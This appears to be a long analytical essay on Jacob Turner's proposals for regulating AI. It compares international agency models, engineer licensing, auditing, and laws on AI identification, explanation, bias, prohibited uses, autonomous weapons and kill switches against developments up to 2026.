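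The obligations can also vary in intensity. In EU law, a regulation applies directly in every member state, a directive sets a result but lets each state choose the means, and a recommendation is not binding. An AI code could similarly impose a strict duty to report serious accidents but only recommend a school syllabus.

A model law is a text that experts draft internationally and that each country may enact as its own, with or without changes. The UN's 1985 model law on commercial arbitration is the basis of legislation in more than 80 countries. A state can adopt a model law without surrendering any power, but it can also delete whatever it dislikes.

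Finally, Turner proposes an International Academy for AI Law and Regulation to develop and spread expertise. Cross thinks this "more realistic" than a treaty, and he is surely right. The UN's shipping agency has run a maritime law institute in Malta since 1988, and an academy would help small countries that cannot afford many AI specialists. Turner has since done some of this work himself. According to his Fountain Court profile, *Jacob Turner*, he has trained judges in two countries on AI and given seminars to the Chinese government and military at the UN's invitation.

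### Enforcement

Turner proposes coordinating the international agency with national regulators, along with monitoring, inspections and sanctions. Sharing the work with national regulators makes sense because they already have staff, courts and powers of search. He uses the EU and the OECD as case studies of how to put pressure on those who do not comply.

The EU can put pressure on its own members. Its Court of Justice can fine a state that ignores a judgment, and in 2021 it ordered Poland to pay a million euros a day in a dispute over judicial independence. When Poland did not pay, the European Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. The EU can also suspend a state's voting rights for serious breaches of the EU's basic values, but only after every other government agrees that there is a breach. For years, Poland and Hungary could protect each other from this. The fines worked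 better because the EU was already sending Poland money that it could withhold, whereas a new AI agency would have nothing similar.

The OECD relies on publicity. Its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are recommendations, but each participating government must set up a national contact point to hear complaints against companies. The contact point can offer mediation and publish its conclusions. According to Fountain Court, Turner used this procedure when he acted for a campaigning organisation against a major accountancy firm. The UK contact point accepted the complaint and called on the firm to change its global human rights policies, although it could not order the firm to do so.

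### Illustration: a developer that moves abroad

Suppose a company in country A builds an AI agent that manages people's savings, and an international code requires independent testing before release. The company does not want to wait, so it moves to country B, whose government has promised not to interfere.

If B has accepted the code, the agency first asks B's regulator to test the agent. If the regulator does nothing, the agency sends inspectors, and the other members can fine B or suspend its vote. Savers in A can also file an OECD-style complaint against the company. This could take years, with the agent on sale throughout. If the code was only a model law, B may have lawfully left out the testing requirement when it enacted the rest.

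If B has never joined, the agency has no authority over B or the company. A and the other members can still ban the untested agent from their own markets, which will hurt the company if most of its customers live there. They could do this without an agency, though an agency would help them apply the same test and act together. But a market ban does little against a developer that gives its model away online. So Turner's scheme is weakest against the countries that cause the most trouble, unless they have some reason to join.

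### Chesterman's nuclear model

In a paper that Turner commented on in draft, Chesterman proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

An early attempt at international control of atomic power failed before a later one succeeded. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed an international body with exclusive control of atomic power, from raw materials to power plants. The Soviet Union distrusted their motives and refused. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed instead that countries share nuclear technology widely for peaceful purposes, and that those receiving it renounce nuclear weapons. The atomic agency was set up four years later to verify that the recipients kept this promise.

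Chesterman's agency would have a narrower job than Turner's. It would enforce a few global "red lines", most clearly against weaponised or uncontainable AI. Industry standards would cover most other risks, and states would remain the main enforcers. Countries are more likely to agree to this than to a general code, and the offer of shared benefits gives poor countries a reason to accept inspections. But the agency would not address much of what worries Turner, such as conflicting rules on ordinary commercial products.

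The nuclear comparison also has limits. Inspectors can weigh uranium and visit reactors, but an AI model is harder to track because a thief can copy it onto a hard drive. In the 1950s, the governments that offered to share nuclear technology controlled it. Today private companies own most of the leading AI models, so a government that promised to share them would first have to persuade or compel its own companies to cooperate.

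### What exists in late 2026

International AI governance has grown much since Turner wrote, but unevenly. A UN advisory body's survey of prominent international efforts, cited in *Silicon Sovereigns*, found that the G7 countries belonged to all of them and more than a hundred other states belonged to none. A series of summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 with a focus on safety. Chesterman thought the Paris meeting of February 2025 at times resembled a trade fair. UKTN's *From Bletchley to Delhi* (2026) describes the fourth summit, in New Delhi, as part of a "truly international forum". The summits produce statements and contacts, but no binding rules.

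In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can make law or carry out inspections. The panel does part of the academy's job by assessing evidence for every government, including those with few experts of their own. The Dialogue lets all governments discuss how to govern AI.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened a binding AI convention for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. The convention resembles the Outer Space Treaty in setting broad principles for each state to carry out. Its obligations also vary in intensity, as they are firmest for public authorities and leave governments more choice over how to deal with private companies. It has a conference of member states to review progress, but no inspectors or fines.

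Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI, with a channel for AI incidents. The dialogue involves the two countries whose agreement matters most, as the space treaty did in its time. So far it provides a way to communicate in a crisis, but no common rules or means of verifying compliance.

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, performs more of the functions Turner proposes than any of these. It is public law that applies across industries, and national authorities and a European AI Office share its enforcement. Regulators can demand information and fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. The Act also covers foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, so the developer in country B would have to comply to keep its European customers. But countries outside the EU had no vote on it, and the EU has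 postponed its duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

Turner's later work reflects this patchwork. In 2024 he and Leah Gardner wrote the chapter on international regulation for a new edition of *The Law of Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook for practising lawyers. According to Fountain Court's *The Law of Artificial Intelligence 2nd edition published* (2024), the chapter covers the EU, the United States, Canada, Australia, China and Singapore, along with principles from bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO. The global agency proposed in *Robot Rules* had not been created. In his practice, Turner has advised INTERPOL and a UN crime research institute on global AI ethics guidance for police and justice systems. He has also advised a Middle Eastern country on drafting its own AI regulations.

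## Rules for the people who build AI and for the systems themselves

Turner designs the regulator that would set the rules before he discusses their content. He divides the rules into those for AI's creators and those for its creations. Rules for creators govern how engineers design a system. Dent-Spargo quotes Turner as describing them as "a set of design ethics", which affect the public only indirectly, through the AI. Rules for creations are constraints that engineers build into the system itself, such as a requirement that a chatbot announce it is a machine.

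In practice, both kinds of rule bind people. Nobody can fine a chatbot for failing to disclose that it is an AI, so a legislature has to place that duty on the company that makes or runs it. The laws that now come closest to Turner's rules for systems all work this way.

### Asking the public first

Turner wants a forum where the public, companies and experts discuss which decisions AI should make and how it should make them. He thinks people accept rules more readily if they helped make them. In a talk posted online by Queen's Law (2019), he gives the example of genetically modified food. As he tells it, interest groups took over the European debate early and persuaded the public, without scientific evidence, that the food was dangerous. Europe now grows almost none. American regulators used citizens' juries and consultation panels to inform and involve people, and most American corn is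 now genetically modified.

Turner's comparison is too simple. He dates these debates to the 1970s, but genetically modified food reached the shops in the 1990s, around the time that mad cow disease destroyed many Europeans' trust in food regulators. American shops also sold it for years without labels, so some people may have accepted it only because they did not know they were buying it.

Turner's notes cite a better precedent, the Warnock committee on human fertilisation and embryology. It took evidence widely, and its 1984 report led to a British authority that licenses fertility clinics and embryo research.

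Consultation can also produce answers that lawmakers should reject. Turner cites the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should kill in an unavoidable crash. Visitors tended to spare the young rather than the old. A German government commission had already said in 2017 that cars must not choose their victims by age.

### Licensing the engineers

Many organisations had published ethical codes for AI engineers by 2018. Turner argues that these codes need practical support, which might include a uniform system of professional regulation and training. In December 2023 he and Tristan Goodman, an AI policy specialist and former solicitor, developed the idea in the Law Society Gazette. Fountain Court Chambers summarises their proposal as a "Hippocratic Oath" for coders, backed by compulsory training and sanctions.

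An oath alone would change little, but an engineer who could lose the right to work would have a strong reason to refuse a dangerous instruction, and could give that reason to the manager. Turner and Goodman point out that even the most junior lawyers are encouraged to question their superiors.

Turner and Goodman would regulate any "individual who develops AI systems in the course of business", whatever the person's job title or degree. "In the course of business" means for pay, and they expressly include salaried staff at non-profits. The definition therefore covers a developer employed by a charity to build a program that reads X-rays. It does not cover a volunteer who writes part of an open-source model in his spare time, even if the charity uses his code and his mistake affects just as many patients.

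This gap is tolerable if a paid developer checks the volunteer's code before it reaches a hospital, because she can then be held responsible for it. It is more serious if volunteers release a finished model that anyone can run at home, since no licensed person has to be involved. Still, a regulator that tried to license hobbyists would have to police what people write on their own computers.

Turner and Goodman borrow the idea of regulating people by function from Britain's financial services industry, where regulators can punish both firms and individuals, and injured customers can also sue. In British banking, regulators approve only senior managers and leave banks to certify most other staff whose jobs could cause serious harm. An AI regulator could likewise adopt a narrower scheme than Turner and Goodman's and concentrate on the few people who approve a system's release.

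Turner and Goodman respond to the objection that licensing would hamper growth by arguing that engineers would gain status, employers would gain assurance about their systems, and Britain could compete on quality. They add that professional services make up 80% of Britain's GDP, but 80% is roughly the share of all services, including shops and restaurants. They do not estimate the cost of licensing, which would depend heavily on whether the training took a week or three years.

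### Sharma's version and its critics

Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, makes a much fuller case for licensing. She starts with the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out during the COVID-19 pandemic. She cites a review of 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course, which found none fit for clinical use. In her view, the engineers had made basic errors that a profession would treat as malpractice.

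Sharma wants a US federal board to license engineers who build commercial AI products, set technical and ethical standards, and discipline those who break them. She exempts academic research and open-source communities, arguing that a doctor doing laboratory research is not practising medicine. Her scheme would therefore not cover the volunteer either. But a new drug normally reaches patients through a licensed doctor, whereas an open-source model can go straight to the public.

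Sharma has a good answer to the problem that engineers on large teams can blame one another. In 1981 a walkway collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. An engineers' professional committee held that the engineer who approved the final design with a seal was responsible for all of it. Sharma would apply the same rule to whoever gives final approval to an AI product.

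Critics of licensing say that professions use it to keep competitors out. Sharma admits that some American requirements are absurd, such as making cosmetologists train for, on average, ten times as many days as emergency medical technicians. She also accepts that medical boards often lack the money to discipline bad doctors. Her remedies include lay board members, proper funding and enforcement by a separate government agency. These are sensible, but they weaken her argument that engineers can govern their profession better than officials can.

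Another objection is that AI engineering has few settled standards to enforce. Commenting on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), Petri Aukia wrote that licensing works well once a field moves slowly, but that in a fast-moving field it would mean teaching and reviewing obsolete skills. Sharma, in *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), responded to this kind of criticism by arguing that standards can start with a ban on the worst practices and grow from there. That seems right for lasting duties, such as recording where training data came from, but an exam on current techniques would quickly become outdated.

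Under her malpractice rule, courts would judge engineers by the customary practice of their profession, which protects careful engineers from juries that do not understand the work. A less obvious weakness is that the rule would also protect engineers who follow careless customs, at least until the board wrote stricter standards.

### Auditors and users

Auditors could check a system without everyone who worked on it needing to be licensed. Dent-Spargo reports that Turner suggests having a specialist panel or an AI audit program review a system for bias at the design stage. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) examines how AI auditing could become a profession, with training, certification and codes of conduct. According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, one of the institute's interviewees thought the simplest way to achieve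 this was to make audits compulsory.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to hire an independent auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The auditors would have lacked the kind of long-settled standards that accountants use. Even those standards do not guarantee independence. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company.

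Turner also suggests a code for members of the public who use AI, similar to a driving licence. This makes sense for someone supervising a heavy robot near other people, but it is hard to justify for someone asking a chatbot for a recipe, and nobody could enforce it in private homes. From February 2025 the EU AI Act required organisations to take steps to ensure that staff who used AI understood it well enough, but it created no test or licence for the general public.

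### Identification

Turner next considers five possible laws for the systems themselves. A law of identification would require AI to disclose that it is AI, so that people know when they are dealing with a machine. In his notes, Turner cites the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who proposed a "Turing Red Flag" law. Walsh named it after the Victorian rule that someone had to walk in front of a motor vehicle with a red flag. He wanted his law to cover online poker, among other things, because players should know if their opponent is a program.

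The EU AI Act now contains a similar duty, which took effect in August 2026. If an AI system will interact directly with people, companies must design it so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must generally disclose that it is artificial. California's bot law, in force since 2019, applies only when someone uses a bot to deceive people in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

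It is hard to say what counts as AI when a person drafts a message and a program rewrites half of it. Fraudsters will also ignore the duty to label AI, which may make people more likely to trust an unlabelled machine.

### Explanation

A law of explanation would require companies to reveal at least part of an AI system's reasoning, so that people can challenge decisions about them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Turner complained in his 2019 talk that this wording came almost unchanged from a 1995 directive. The word "logic" describes a decision tree better than it describes the weights of a neural network.

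The EU's Court of Justice made the duty more workable in 2025, in a case about a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how her data had been used, and that a complex formula was not enough. The court said it might be sufficient to tell her how different data would have changed the result. Turner had suggested this kind of "counterfactual" explanation in 2019, when discussing a Canadian draft. A company can often produce one by changing a detail such as the applicant's income and running the program again, without tracing every weight.

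Turner worked on an earlier case testing the GDPR, which drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Chambers' publicity often describes him as representing the drivers, but the lawyer Anton Ekker represented them with Turner's assistance (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021). In March 2021 an Amsterdam court gave the drivers a partial victory. According to Fountain Court Chambers, it ordered both companies to disclose some data, but found that people at Uber had played a meaningful part in its fraud checks. That finding mattered because the GDPR gives extra protection against decisions made solely by machines.

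The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding in April 2023, concluding that the human reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted by Fountain Court). Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the companies could not use trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by the drivers' union ADCU, reports that Uber had to disclose the factors behind the dismissals and their weighting. That October, a court penalised Uber for failing to do so.

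Explaining a system in general is easier than explaining one decision. Turner helped Healthily, which makes a medical symptom checker, publish an "explainability statement" about why it uses AI and how it designed the system. *Best Practice AI*, a case study on the UK government's website, presents the statement as a guide for users, customers and regulators. The statement does not tell a patient why the app gave her particular advice. Turner's profile at Fountain Court says that the UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, "approved" the statement. Simmons & Simmons' *Simmons advises on world's first AI Explainability Statement* uses the weaker word "reviewed", and quotes the regulator as saying that Healthily had received feedback.

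American courts have relied on the constitutional right to due process. In *State v Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let a judge consider a secret risk score when sentencing a man. A federal court in Texas was more sympathetic to Houston teachers whose jobs depended on secret performance scores, but the case settled before trial. Turner doubts that a European court would have decided *Loomis* the same way.

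Litigants may also need an explanation when their opponents use AI. According to his profile, Turner acted for nine banks that investors sued over a cartel's manipulation of foreign exchange markets. The investors sought to use AI to generate instances of the alleged manipulation, apparently the first attempt anywhere to plead and prove a claim this way. A bank cannot properly answer such an allegation unless it can find out why the program selected a particular trade.

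### Bias

The third law would limit bias. Turner's notes cite a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of three commercial programs that identified people's sex from photographs. The programs made almost no mistakes with light-skinned men, but the worst of them was wrong about roughly a third of dark-skinned women. This is a fault that better training data can reduce.

Other cases are harder because reasonable definitions of fairness conflict. Suppose a program predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 100 people. Fifty people in the first group will reoffend, and 20 in the second. In both groups the program catches 80% of future reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who will not reoffend, or 20%, and only 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5%. A person who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely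 to be flagged in the first group. While the groups reoffend at different rates, no program can equalise all three measures unless it makes no mistakes.

According to Dent-Spargo, Turner accepts that AI will probably never be entirely free of bias, and wants it to reflect the values of the society that created it. That goal is not much help if the society is prejudiced or disagrees about which kind of fairness matters most.

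New York City requires something close to the review Turner suggests. Since July 2023 it has enforced a law requiring employers who use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary, though they don't have to achieve any particular score. The EU AI Act will go further once its postponed duties for high-risk systems apply, because the makers of those systems will have to look for bias in their data and take steps to correct it.

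Regulators can also investigate bias under existing law. Fountain Court says Turner defended the first AI company that the Information Commissioner's Office investigated for alleged algorithmic bias, in 2022 and 2023. The regulator took no enforcement action and published nothing, which was good for the client but left other companies with no guidance on what the regulator considers acceptable.

### Limits on use, including weapons

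A fourth law would set out any areas where AI may not operate. The EU AI Act has banned several uses since February 2025, including some kinds of social scoring. Such bans are easiest to apply when the use itself is objectionable. If the law instead reserves a decision for humans, someone has to judge whether a human really makes it. Uber's reviewers show that a company can easily add a person to the process without letting that person decide.

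Turner told The Jewish Chronicle that his background included the law of autonomous weapons, and he has opposed banning them. In 2017, after 116 technology experts called for a ban, he argued in *We should regulate, not ban killer robots* that China, Russia and the United States would not give up a military advantage. He also thought a ban would be hard to apply because the same program can serve many purposes. Software that finds missing people, for example, could also find someone to assassinate. He added that robots do not get tired or vengeful and could cause fewer civilian deaths than human soldiers. He preferred binding rules on when and how armies may use autonomous weapons.

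The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* defends a ban on autonomous weapons by citing the successful bans on biological weapons and blinding lasers. The laser ban is a useful answer to Turner's point about multi-purpose technology, because it prohibits weapons designed to blind people permanently but still allows surgeons to use lasers. However, armies had less to lose by giving up blinding lasers than they would by giving up autonomous weapons.

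Turner acknowledges that regulating autonomous weapons would also be difficult. The laws of war forbid attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders judge this case by case, and no treaty specifies how many civilian deaths a given military advantage would justify. Turner thinks people will have to find some way of codifying these judgments for machines. A government could also combine regulation with a ban, as the Red Cross has recommended since 2021, by prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricting the rest.

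Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing a treaty. A group of government experts has worked on a draft text, but states disagree about whether any rules should be binding. The United States has favoured a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

### The kill switch

Turner's last law might oblige makers to include a way of safely interrupting an AI system, temporarily or for good. Safety is important here because cutting the power to a car on a motorway or to a patient's ventilator could kill someone. Under the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, the people overseeing a high-risk system must, where appropriate, be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The EU has postponed this duty too.

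California's vetoed 2024 bill would have imposed a broader duty by requiring developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. But the duty covered only copies under the developer's control, since a company cannot switch off a model that others have downloaded and run on their own machines. For those copies, a legal duty would have to fall on whoever runs them or apply before the developer releases the model.
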